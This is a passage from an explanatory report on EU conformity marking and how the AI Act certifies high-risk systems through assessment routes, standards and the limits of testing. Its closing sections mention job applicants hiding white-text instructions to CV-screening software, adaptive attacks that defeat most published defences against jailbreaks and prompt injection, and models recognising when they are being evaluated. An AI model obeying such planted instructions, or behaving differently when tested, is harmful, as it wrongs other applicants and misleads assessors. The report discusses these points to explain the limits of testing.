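The State Administration for Market Regulation and its local offices enforce the rules. They can fine a seller of uncertified goods between 50,000 and 200,000 yuan and confiscate the proceeds. China's aviation regulator also uses the mark. Since June 2025, after a series of battery fires, it has banned power banks without a clear CCC mark from domestic flights. Airport guards, who can't test a battery, can enforce the ban by looking for the mark.

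### Britain's UKCA mark

Britain copied the EU's system when it left the single market. Its UKCA mark, introduced in 2021, uses much the same essential requirements and modules. Manufacturers may assess many products themselves, and "approved bodies", the British equivalent of notified bodies, handle the rest. The Office for Product Safety and Standards and local trading standards officers enforce the rules for consumer goods, while the Health and Safety Executive enforces those for machinery used at work.

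The UK government meant the UKCA mark to replace the CE mark in Great Britain. It postponed the deadline twice, then announced in 2023 that it would accept the CE mark indefinitely for most goods, and changed the law in 2024 to allow this. Medical devices have separate arrangements. Northern Ireland still follows the EU's rules.

Where Britain requires a mark, a product can carry either the EU's CE mark or the British UKCA mark. A company that sells in both markets needs the CE mark anyway, so it has little reason to add the British one. British buyers get a wider choice of goods, but they depend partly on notified bodies that British authorities neither appoint nor supervise. A country that introduced its own AI mark could be in the same position if a larger market already had one.

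### The Cyber Resilience Act

The template behind the CE mark focuses on when a product first goes on the market. Ashton reports that the Commission's 2022 evaluation found this approach a poor fit for goods that people repair or recycle. This approach fits software even worse, because makers change their programs every few weeks and attackers keep finding new flaws in old ones. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 still extends the CE mark to software, and it is the closest model for regulating AI among the EU's product laws.

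The Act covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, with exceptions for products such as medical devices and cars that have their own rules. Software makers put the CE mark on the declaration of conformity or on the website that accompanies the software. To meet the essential requirements, a product must have secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, and its maker must fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period. That period must last at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time.

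The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in stages. The rules for notified bodies have applied since 11 June 2026. Reporting duties followed on 11 September, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. A maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product now has 24 hours to send the authorities a first warning, even if the product was already on sale when the duties began. The remaining requirements, including the CE mark, are due to apply from 11 December 2027.

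The assessment routes depend on the product's class:

| Class | Examples | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Photo editors, computer games | Module A is enough |
| Important, class I | Password managers, browsers, operating systems, home security cameras | Module A only if the maker fully applies harmonised standards, common specifications or a suitable EU cybersecurity certification scheme; otherwise B with C, or H |
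| Important, class II | Firewalls, software that runs virtual machines | B with C, H, or a suitable EU cybersecurity certificate |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart-meter gateways | An EU cybersecurity certificate if the Commission requires one; otherwise as for class II |

The table does not include module D. A factory audit would add little for software because every copy of a program is identical, so the assessor concentrates on the design and the maker's procedures. Classes depend on what a product does, so a small firewall company has the same assessment routes as a large one. If no suitable standard, specification or scheme exists for class I products such as password managers when the Act applies in full, every maker of these products will need a notified body.

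As an exception, makers of important products that qualify as free and open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, may use module A if they publish the technical documentation. Outsiders can then inspect the evidence, but no one is required to.

If the toy rabbit had a microphone and an internet connection, it would also fall under the Act. Connected toys that speak or film are in class I, so the maker would have to protect the rabbit from hackers as well as strengthen its seams. The maker would still draw up a single declaration covering both laws, and the rabbit would have one CE mark. A parent might not be able to tell from the label whether the maker had assessed the seams itself and hired a notified body for the software, or the reverse.

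## How an AI system gets the CE mark under the AI Act

The AI Act follows the same template as the laws on toys and connected software, but a provider first has to work out whether its system is high-risk. Three invented products show how this works: a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs, a face-recognition system that searches recorded video for people on a police list, and hospital software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans.

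### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

The CV tool and the face-recognition system are high-risk because of their use. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. The list includes filtering job applications, under employment, and remote biometric identification, under biometrics, which means recognising people from a distance without their taking part.

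The stroke software is high-risk under a separate rule for regulated products. The rule covers AI that is such a product, or a safety component of one, if the law governing that product requires a third-party assessment. EU medical-device law requires one for this kind of diagnostic software.

Whether an AI system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider specifies, according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. The same language model could run a tool for ranking job applicants and a recipe app, and only the ranking tool would be high-risk. Sales material counts towards the specified purpose as well as the instructions, so a provider can't advertise a tool for ranking applicants and deny that purpose in the small print.

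A provider can still argue that a system on the list poses no significant risk of harm. The system must also meet at least one of the four conditions in *Article 6*, the European Commission's official page with the classification rules. It may perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, look for patterns in past human decisions without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A program that only converts CVs to a uniform layout could qualify.

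The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their likely performance at work. Ranking job applicants by their CVs is a clear example. Providers also can't avoid the rules by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts. The law firm Gowling WLG reports that the Commission's draft guidelines allow authorities to treat connected AI systems as a single system.

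A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before sale, show it to authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The original Act required the database entry to include a short summary of this reasoning. The 2026 amendment dropped the summary to simplify registration, so the public will see which condition the provider relied on but not why it thinks the condition applies.

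Nobody checks this decision in advance. A provider that wrongly exempts its tool skips every later step, and its customers see no CE mark, as with any tool that is not high-risk. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with examples, but it was still consulting on drafts until 23 June, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

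### Regulated products and their gaps

For AI inside a product, much depends on whether it is a "safety component". The amended definition in *Digital Omnibus on AI* covers components that prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure would endanger them. It excludes AI used solely for convenience, performance or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that shortens the wait for a lift is excluded unless a fault in it could injure a passenger.

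This rule makes the AI Act depend on risk classes that lawmakers drew up for other purposes. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Germany's national accreditation body, matches the Act's routes to the procedures in each product law. It finds that a product without a compulsory outside assessment is not high-risk, even if AI controls its safety. The product law may have put the product in a low class because it is fairly harmless without AI, and adding AI does not change the class.

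The most serious example Jacobs and colleagues give is custom-made medical software. Medical-device law controls most custom-made devices in other ways, so it exempts them from outside assessment, including some whose errors could kill. As a result, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply to them either. The researchers think lawmakers probably did not intend this and call for an urgent correction. The 2026 amendment did not make one.

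For toys, it was unclear whether the law "requires" an outside assessment. If the toy rabbit had a heated belly and an AI component to stop it from burning a child, its maker would need one only if it couldn't rely fully on harmonised standards. Jacobs and colleagues argued that such a toy must still count as high-risk, because otherwise one of the Act's rules on standards would have no purpose. The amended text supports their reading. The maker may assess the rabbit alone, but only if it applies standards or common specifications that cover the AI Act's requirements as well as standards for the toy.

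### What the system has to meet

Articles 8 to 15 contain the requirements. The CV tool's provider must look for ways the tool could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and examine them for bias. Before sale, it must test the tool against metrics and thresholds it defined beforehand.

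The tool must also keep automatic logs, let a person oversee it, and reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the instructions, the provider must tell employers how accurate the tool is and what could make it less accurate. A separate article requires the provider to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. Small companies may use a simplified form for the technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept it.

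For face recognition, the logs must also show when each search took place, which database the system used, which images produced a match and who checked the result. Normally at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for the police.

None of these articles contains a number like the 70 newtons for the rabbit's seams. The provider must reduce risks until it can judge what remains "to be acceptable", in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces. The Act sets no limit for error rates or for differences between groups of applicants. Harmonised standards should supply some of the detail, but they were still pending when Jacobs and colleagues published their study in July 2026.

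If the CV tool runs on another company's model, the two companies must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the model's supplier will provide. The agreement must let the tool's provider comply fully with the Act. This gives a small company a legal basis for asking how the model fails, although it may still have little power to negotiate the details.

### Who assesses the system

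Article 43 contains the rules on assessment. The table shows how they apply to the examples.

| System | Assessor | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| CV tool, and listed uses in the other areas outside biometrics | The provider | Annex VI |
| Face recognition, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or an outside body, as the provider chooses | Annex VI or VII |
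| Face recognition in all other cases | An outside body | Annex VII |
| Stroke software | A notified body | The medical-device procedure, extended to cover the AI Act |
| Toy rabbit with an AI safety component | The maker, if standards cover everything; otherwise a notified body | The toy procedure, extended to cover the AI Act |

Annex VI sets out the self-assessment procedure. The CV tool's provider checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, then examines its technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the requirements. It also verifies that its development process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation. No outsider has to read any of this before the tool goes on sale.

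Under Annex VII, a notified body audits the provider's quality management system and examines the AI system's technical documentation. The procedure resembles module H1. Where necessary, the body gets full access to the provider's training and testing data. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out suitable tests of its own. It can also get access to the trained model and its parameters, but only when all other reasonable ways of checking have failed.

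If the training data don't meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. If the system passes, the body issues a certificate valid for up to four years for listed uses and up to five for regulated products. The body then audits the provider periodically and may run more tests. Annex VI doesn't require such audits, so although the CV tool's provider must monitor the tool after sale, no outside assessor regularly checks that it does.

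The provider of the face-recognition system can choose self-assessment only if standards or common specifications cover all the requirements and it has applied them in full. Otherwise, for example if the standards are not ready in time, it will need an outside assessor, called a notified body. A provider selling to private customers may choose any notified body. For systems meant for the police, or for immigration and asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. This keeps sensitive police technology away from commercial assessors, but the authority may later have to investigate a system it approved.

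Another exception applies when a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, is responsible for any outside assessment the system needs. The office must delegate the work to notified bodies, which the provider pays directly. The rule mostly excludes AI in regulated products, so it will matter mainly for biometric systems.

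### Why most listed uses have no outside assessor

In seven of the eight areas in Annex III, providers assess their own systems. According to the Act's preamble, existing certifiers have experience in product safety, but these systems pose different kinds of risk. A laboratory that can test a circular saw, for example, may not know how to judge whether a hiring tool is fair. Lawmakers therefore limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase", with biometrics as the exception.

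This is a reasonable argument for delay, since a certificate from an incompetent assessor would mislead buyers. It is a weaker argument for trusting the provider, who may know just as little about judging fairness and makes money if the tool passes. When no standard exists, toy law requires an outsider to examine the rabbit, but the AI Act still lets the CV tool's provider assess the tool alone, like the maker of an ordinary packaging machine. The provider then interprets the vague requirements and decides whether it has met them.

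Article 43 allows the Commission to extend all or part of Annex VII to the other seven areas without a new law. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity, which is already in doubt.

### How the medical device is assessed

The maker of the stroke software uses the normal procedure for medical devices, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements at the same time. One technical file and one declaration cover both laws. If a medical device also has one of the uses listed in Annex III, its maker still uses the medical-device procedure.

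The original Act had a weakness because some product laws let a notified body approve a design without auditing the maker's quality management system. Jacobs and colleagues criticised this because an AI system can behave unpredictably or get worse in use, so a single inspection doesn't show how the company would deal with problems. The Commission's draft amendment added the audit but dropped the examination of the AI system's documentation, so some products could have been approved on an audit of the company alone. The final text requires both the audit and the examination of the documentation.

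The AI Act's requirements for medical devices may still be reduced. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where a product law already gives equal or better protection, so that the matching AI Act duties can be limited. This must not lower the overall level of protection.

### Declaration, mark and registration

After a successful assessment, the provider signs the declaration of conformity. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the CE mark does not protect the provider from product-liability claims. Importers and distributors must check that the system has the mark and the declaration before they pass it on.

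Software has no surface to print on, so the Act allows a digital CE mark. According to the European Commission's *Article 48*, users must be able to access it easily through the system's interface, a machine-readable code or other electronic means. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 129*, AI embedded in a physical product should have a physical mark, which a digital one may supplement. The CV tool's mark might be on its login page or in an "about" menu.

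If a notified body is responsible for the assessment, its number follows the CE letters. The number must also appear in any advertising that says the system qualifies for the mark. For listed uses, this makes the AI mark more informative than the one on a toy, which may not show that an outside body examined the design. An employer who knows the rule can tell from a missing number that only the provider assessed a CV-screening tool, though most employers probably won't know it.

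Before selling a system for a listed use, the provider must also register itself and the system in the EU database. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. Public authorities that use a high-risk system must register as well, and they may not use one that its provider hasn't registered. The CV tool's entry will be public, while the police system's entry goes into a restricted section. The stroke software isn't in this database because the duty covers only the uses in Annex III.

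### The new dates

The amendment moved the start date of the rules for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and of those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union argued that keeping the old dates while standards and guidance were still late would have raised costs without justification.

The delay makes most sense for face recognition, because without standards every provider would have had to find an outside assessor at once. The CV tool's provider could have assessed its own tool without standards. The delay gives that provider more time and perhaps clearer instructions, but job applicants wait 16 months longer for protection.

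Some systems will stay on sale without a mark after these dates. A high-risk system already on the market needs to comply only if its design changes significantly. According to the amending regulation's preamble, one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model while the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

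This gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid large changes. In December 2028, an employer might find two similar CV tools on sale, a newer one with the CE mark and an older one lawfully without it. The older tool may be just as safe, but its provider has not had to show that it meets the Act's requirements.

### A single application for notified bodies

An organisation that assesses medical devices has already had its competence and independence officially reviewed. The amendment avoids a second full review by letting the organisation submit a single application and undergo one combined assessment under the AI Act and the product law, provided the product law offers such a procedure. An organisation that works under several product laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act.

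The approval specifies the kinds of AI that the organisation may assess, so an organisation competent to assess AI that analyses brain scans does not automatically qualify to assess a chatbot. A new list of codes separates machine learning on images from machine learning on text, for example, and has entries for generative AI and emerging technologies such as AI agents.

Bodies that already assess products under existing rules can also check AI Act requirements if an earlier review of them covered certain points on independence and expertise. They must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The preamble describes this as an 18-month power, which would end about six months before the rules for medical devices begin. It therefore helps only makers who want an early assessment.

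### Why machinery left the direct regime

The original AI Act divided product laws into two groups. Its requirements apply directly to products covered by the first group, such as toys and medical devices. For products covered by the second, such as cars and aircraft, the requirements take effect only once the EU has written them into the product's own law. The 2026 amendment moved machinery from the first group to the second.

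The Commission must set new requirements for high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. It has to do this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. The delegated act must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery has its own standards for AI, makers can use those written for the AI Act.

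In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue against the change on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation. They describe a forklift whose AI is supposed to detect people and brake. A colleague steps out from behind boxes and the system fails to detect him, so the driver has to brake by hand. Afterwards nobody can find out whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault, because there is no record.

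Ståhl and Romani object that lawmakers replaced known requirements with ones that nobody has written yet. They argue that standards can't fill the gap because a standard explains how to meet a legal duty but can't create one. They say manufacturers also suffer from not knowing which rules will apply, and they attribute the change to lobbying by parts of the machinery industry.

The case for the change is that a forklift maker already has to follow the Machinery Regulation, and one law adapted to machines would be easier to apply than two overlapping ones. The Machinery Regulation also has its own rule on outside assessment for safety components that evolve through machine learning, though this may not cover the forklift if its model stays fixed after training.

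The timing is less alarming than the unions suggest. Even if machinery had stayed in the first group, the AI Act's product requirements would not have applied until 2 August 2028, which is also the deadline for the new machinery rules. If the Commission meets that deadline, workers will get the machinery rules no later than the requirements for other regulated products take effect. If it is late, machines will have no equivalent requirements until the rules arrive, whereas the AI Act's would have applied automatically. The Commission has already missed its deadline for the classification guidelines.

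The unions' argument about duplication is stronger. Ståhl and Romani say that the AI Act already had ways to avoid it, and the amending regulation's preamble lists several, such as adding AI risks to a company's existing procedures. For products that stayed in the first group, lawmakers limited only the duties that overlap, and they could have done the same for machinery.

The list of rules to carry over also leaves out the AI Act's duties for deployers. One of these normally requires an employer to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. After the change, the AI Act won't require this for the forklift, though other labour or safety laws may require something similar.

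### How the AI Act compares with product safety

| | AI Act | Toys | Medical devices | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is assessed | A system for a stated purpose, and the provider's quality management | The toy's design and production | The device, usually with its maker's quality management | The product and how its maker handles vulnerabilities |
| Harms covered | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Health and safety | Health and safety | Cybersecurity risks |
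| Self-assessment | Always in seven of eight listed areas; in biometrics if standards cover everything | If standards cover everything | Mainly for the lowest risk class | For ordinary products; for some important ones if standards cover everything |
| Role of intended purpose | Decides whether the requirements apply | Matters, but foreseeable play counts too | Decides the risk class | Matters, but the class depends on the product's core function |
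| Duties of users | Many, for organisations that use the system | None | Few | None for ordinary users |
| Where the mark is | In the interface, or on the product or its documents | On the toy, its label or packaging | On the device, its packaging or instructions | On the product, or for software on the declaration or website |

The borrowed model fits the stroke software best. The software has one stated purpose, and trained staff use it in a setting the maker can describe. The maker can compare its output with later diagnoses, and the notified body is used to judging clinical evidence. The AI Act mostly adds requirements on data, logs and oversight to a certification system that already works for medical devices.

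It fits the CV tool much less well, first because the harms are harder to test for. An engineer can pull on a rabbit's seam until it breaks, and others can repeat the test. There is no such test for unfair rejection, and people disagree about what counts as unfair. One provider might aim for equal rejection rates across groups and another for equal error rates, and a tool can meet one measure while failing the other. Lawmakers seem to have foreseen the difficulty, since the Commission may write common specifications if standards don't adequately address fundamental rights.

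Intended purpose is a weak basis for regulating general-purpose software. A toy must be safe in any foreseeable play, including play its maker did not intend. The AI Act also requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse, but only for systems already classed as high-risk. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because its developer can foresee that employers could easily use it to rank applicants.

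The Act tries to close the gap by treating whoever changes a system's purpose as its new provider. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a CV-screening tool would have to assess it and apply the CE mark. The chatbot's developer must then provide documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A developer can include this restriction in its terms of use, leaving the employer responsible for a system it can't inspect. Many employers won't realise that they have become providers.

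Product laws place few duties on users because most of the danger is in the product. With a CV tool, much depends on the employer, who might reject everyone below a certain score or read every application whatever its score. The Act therefore requires deployers, such as this employer, to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they think its use poses a serious risk, they must suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities. The CE mark covers only the provider's duties, not how the employer uses the tool.

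The employer's staff can see the CV tool's CE mark, but the job applicant can't. The employer must tell her that it is using a high-risk system to help make a decision about her, though the Act does not expressly require it to name the product. If she learns the name, she can look the tool up in the EU database. Someone whose face comes up in a police search can't look up the system used, because the public has no access to the part of the database that lists police systems.

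## What is tested, and what testing can show

A job applicant who looks up the CV tool in the EU database will learn that its provider has declared it compliant with the AI Act. The Act requires, among other things, "an appropriate level of accuracy". Before anyone can check whether the tool meets that requirement, somebody has to decide what counts as an error, how to look for errors and how many are too many.

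### Turning "appropriate" into a number

Suppose the CV tool ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. To test it, the provider needs CVs for which it knows the right answer. The maker of the stroke software can use later diagnoses, but rejected applicants never start the job, so the CV tool's provider needs a substitute. It might ask two experienced recruiters to read 1,000 CVs separately, and count an applicant as suitable if both recommend an interview. It could then require the tool to put at least 90% of the suitable applicants in the top half of its ranking. An assessor can check this by running the tool on the same CVs, or on a fresh set, and counting how many suitable applicants it puts in the top half.

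A careless choice at any step can make the result look better than it is. If both recruiters undervalue applicants with foreign names, a tool that copies their prejudice will score well. Overall accuracy can also be misleading. If 2% of the scans in a test show a stroke, software that never reports one is right 98% of the time. The assessor therefore needs to know what share of strokes the software finds and how often it wrongly flags a patient who hasn't had one.

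JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing the harmonised standards for the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the public draft of the standard on quality management, requires providers to translate the legal requirements into explicit features of the system that are complete, unambiguous, verifiable and consistent with one another. Their test plans must include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting a result, and must describe the test conditions so that someone else can repeat the test.

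The draft doesn't set the limits, so the CV tool's provider chooses its own figure and writes it down. An assessor can object if the provider never ran the test or ran it on the wrong kind of applicant. But if the assessor only thinks 90% is too low, the draft has no figure to support the objection.

### The standards so far

National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, vote on JTC 21's drafts. A draft first goes to "enquiry", a round of comments and voting, and then normally to a formal vote. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks after publication whether the standard accurately reflects the law, and only then cites it in the Official Journal.

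The standards are late, so in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft with a positive enquiry could skip the formal vote, and that JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The quality-management draft went to enquiry soon afterwards and failed. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft drew 1,288 comments and lacked enough support, both in the number of national members in favour and in the population they represent. A formal vote on a revised text closed on 11 June 2026.

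The result is EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as the first standard in support of the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) lists its adoption on 12 July and its entry into force as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

The other standards are at earlier stages. The table draws on a July data sheet from Luxembourg, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), and on four catalogue entries that are later or more detailed. Two are from DIN, *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *AI trustworthiness framework*, and two are from a standards seller, iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1* and *prEN 18282*. "prEN" marks a draft.

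| Subject | Standard | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | In force as a harmonised standard since October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | German public enquiry ended on 11 November 2026 |
| Quality of datasets | prEN 18284 | In development, July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development, July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Sent to enquiry in May 2026; the catalogue gives May 2027 for publication |
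| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development, July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development, July 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Listed as a project begun on 4 August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 |

The one finished harmonised standard covers how a provider runs its company. An annex to the 2025 draft matches the standard's clauses to the Act's article on quality management and to the duties to keep technical documentation and monitor a system after sale. The annex lists none of the Act's requirements on data, human oversight or accuracy, so providers do not yet have a harmonised standard for how well their systems work.

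The accuracy standard is formally at an earlier stage than it was in February 2026, when accuracy and robustness shared a draft that the working group was about to send to the Commission. JTC 21 has since divided the material differently, and accuracy is now a separate project that began in August. The quality-management standard took about a year to go from enquiry draft to citation. If the accuracy standard takes as long, its enquiry draft has to go out by about the end of 2026 to be ready when the postponed rules for the CV tool start to apply in December 2027.

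### What the risk-management draft requires

The draft on risk management will matter most for deciding how safe a system must be. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) treats risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. The provider first sets criteria for which risks it will accept. It identifies hazards in the intended use and foreseeable misuse, and estimates the risk from each. It tests the system, reduces the risks and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, for each hazard and for the system as a whole. After sale, the provider monitors the system's behaviour and repeats the process.

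The draft requires objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A single level is unlikely to suit both the stroke software and the CV tool. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, does not set levels either. That works tolerably well for medical devices because a notified body reviews the maker's criteria for all but the least risky ones. The CV tool can go on sale without any outside review of its criteria.

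### If the standards are not ready

The Commission's original proposal for the amendment, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, would have linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. The final law has fixed dates, so the rules will apply even if the standards are missing.

The CV tool's provider would then have to assess its tool against the Act's text, without a presumption of conformity. It must still document how it intends to comply, and it may borrow methods from international standards or draft standards. If an authority later asks why 90% was an appropriate level of accuracy, the provider itself has to justify the figure.

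The face-recognition provider would need an outside assessor, and that assessor would have no agreed test either. One notified body might accept an error rate that another rejects. The Commission could fill the gap with common specifications, but whoever writes them would still have to decide which measure to use and where to set the limit.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies that sell AI often advertise a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. The standard covers an organisation's management system, meaning the policies and procedures it uses to run its work on AI. It requires the организation to assign responsibilities, assess risks, set objectives, review its own performance and correct its mistakes. An auditor examines records and interviews staff to check that this happens. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the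 bodies that issue the certificates.

Suppose the CV tool's provider sets itself the objective of putting 60% of suitable applicants in the top half of the ranking, where a random order would put 50%. The provider tests the tool every quarter, records that it has met the objective and discusses the result at a management meeting. A good auditor might question such a low target, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum accuracy, so the provider could still get a certificate for a nearly useless tool. A rival with an excellent tool but untidy records might not get one.

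The certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act either. According to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the final law. ETUC's newsletter reports that CEN and CENELEC planned to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but not as a harmonised one.

A company can reuse work it did for the certificate, because the European quality-management draft has much the same structure as ISO/IEC 42001. But a table in the draft comparing the two lists no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 to the draft's clauses on a strategy for complying with the law, or to its chapter on operation, which covers suppliers, changes to the system and serious incidents. The draft also defines quality as meeting the legal requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental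 rights, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 gives a company more freedom to choose its objectives.

### What a clean test run shows

Even a well-chosen test on the product itself has limits. If an assessor holds 3,000 test conversations with a chatbot and sees no dangerous answer, the chatbot might still give one later, and simple arithmetic shows how often that could happen.

Let p be the chance that a single conversation goes wrong. If the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

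(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. For 3,000 trials, that is 1 in 1,000. A chatbot with that failure rate and a million conversations a day would fail about 1,000 times daily.

The chatbot may be much better than this, and may never fail. The bound is the highest failure rate that is still plausible after the test. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, about three out of four assessors who ran 3,000 trials would see no failures, and the public would still see about 100 failures a day.

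| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound allows, at a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The inspector who had to test 300 toy rabbits to detect a 1% defect rate used the same formula. Unlike a weak seam in one rabbit, which endangers one child, a flaw in a chatbot is present in every copy and every conversation.

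A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. An assessor who sees one failure in 3,000 questions can rule out only failure rates above roughly 1 in 630. If the provider fixes that answer and the system then passes the same 3,000 questions, the assessor learns little more than that the fix worked on those questions.

Whether 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on the harm. Employers might tolerate a tool that misplaces one CV in a thousand, since human recruiters surely do worse, but nobody would accept a surgical robot that injured one patient in a thousand through a software fault. Severe failures must be shown to be rarer, which takes more trials. If an expert needs five minutes to judge each answer, 3,000 trials take 250 hours and 3 million take 250,000 hours, or about 140 years for one person working full time. Assessors can use another AI model to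 judge the answers, but its mistakes would then affect the results.

### How real use breaks the assumptions

The 3/n bound assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, that the assessor notices every failure, and that the system doesn't change afterwards. Any of these assumptions can be wrong, and the error usually makes the system look safer than it is.

An assessor can easily make trials dependent by accident, for example by writing 100 questions and rewording each one 30 times. If the chatbot tends to handle all versions of a question alike, the 3,000 trials provide little more information than 100 independent ones, and the bound is closer to 3% than to 0.1%.

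Overlooked failures have a milder effect. If the assessor recognises only 80% of the dangerous answers, the bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. Making this correction requires knowing the assessor's detection rate, which takes a separate test to measure.

A good average can also hide the fact that one group was barely tested. If only 30 of 3,000 test CVs come from applicants over 60, and the system makes no errors on those 30, its true error rate for that group could still be as high as about 10%. This is why the AI Act requires representative data, and why JTC 21's draft on datasets defines ways to measure representativeness.

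After the CV tool goes on sale, applicants start using chatbots to polish their CVs, and the phrases that used to distinguish careful applicants now appear in everyone's. The tool hasn't changed, but it was tested on CVs unlike the ones it now receives.

The calculation is even less reliable against a deliberate attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random. Some applicants, for example, hide instructions to the software in white text on a white page. This trick may be so rare in ordinary CVs that 3,000 random trials would miss it, yet anyone who learns of it can use it every time. The failure rate in random trials is therefore nearly irrelevant to attacks. Security against them depends on how much skill and effort it takes to find an input that works, which assessors try to measure by hiring people to attack the system.

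The results of such attack tests depend on the skill of the attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against attempts to make language models break their rules or obey hidden instructions. For most of these defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. A mark based on the original tests would have certified protection that a determined attacker could bypass.

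Finally, people give general-purpose systems tasks that nobody foresaw. An assessor can list the inputs to a brake-light sensor and at least describe those to a CV tool, but no one can draw a random sample of what people will ask a chatbot next year. The AI Act partly avoids this problem by having providers test a system for its intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, which is manageable for the stroke software. When someone turns a chatbot into a hiring tool, the test covers hiring but leaves out most of what the underlying model can do.

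### How reliable AI evaluations are

Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare language models. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Many were meant to measure a broad quality, such as reasoning or harmlessness, but did not define it clearly. An assessor who relied on a benchmark with both flaws would not know how large the error in a score was, or exactly what the score measured.

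Another problem is that some models can tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of test material and records of real use from 61 datasets and asked which was which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, while people scored 0.92. Much stronger models have since replaced those tested, which were from early 2025.

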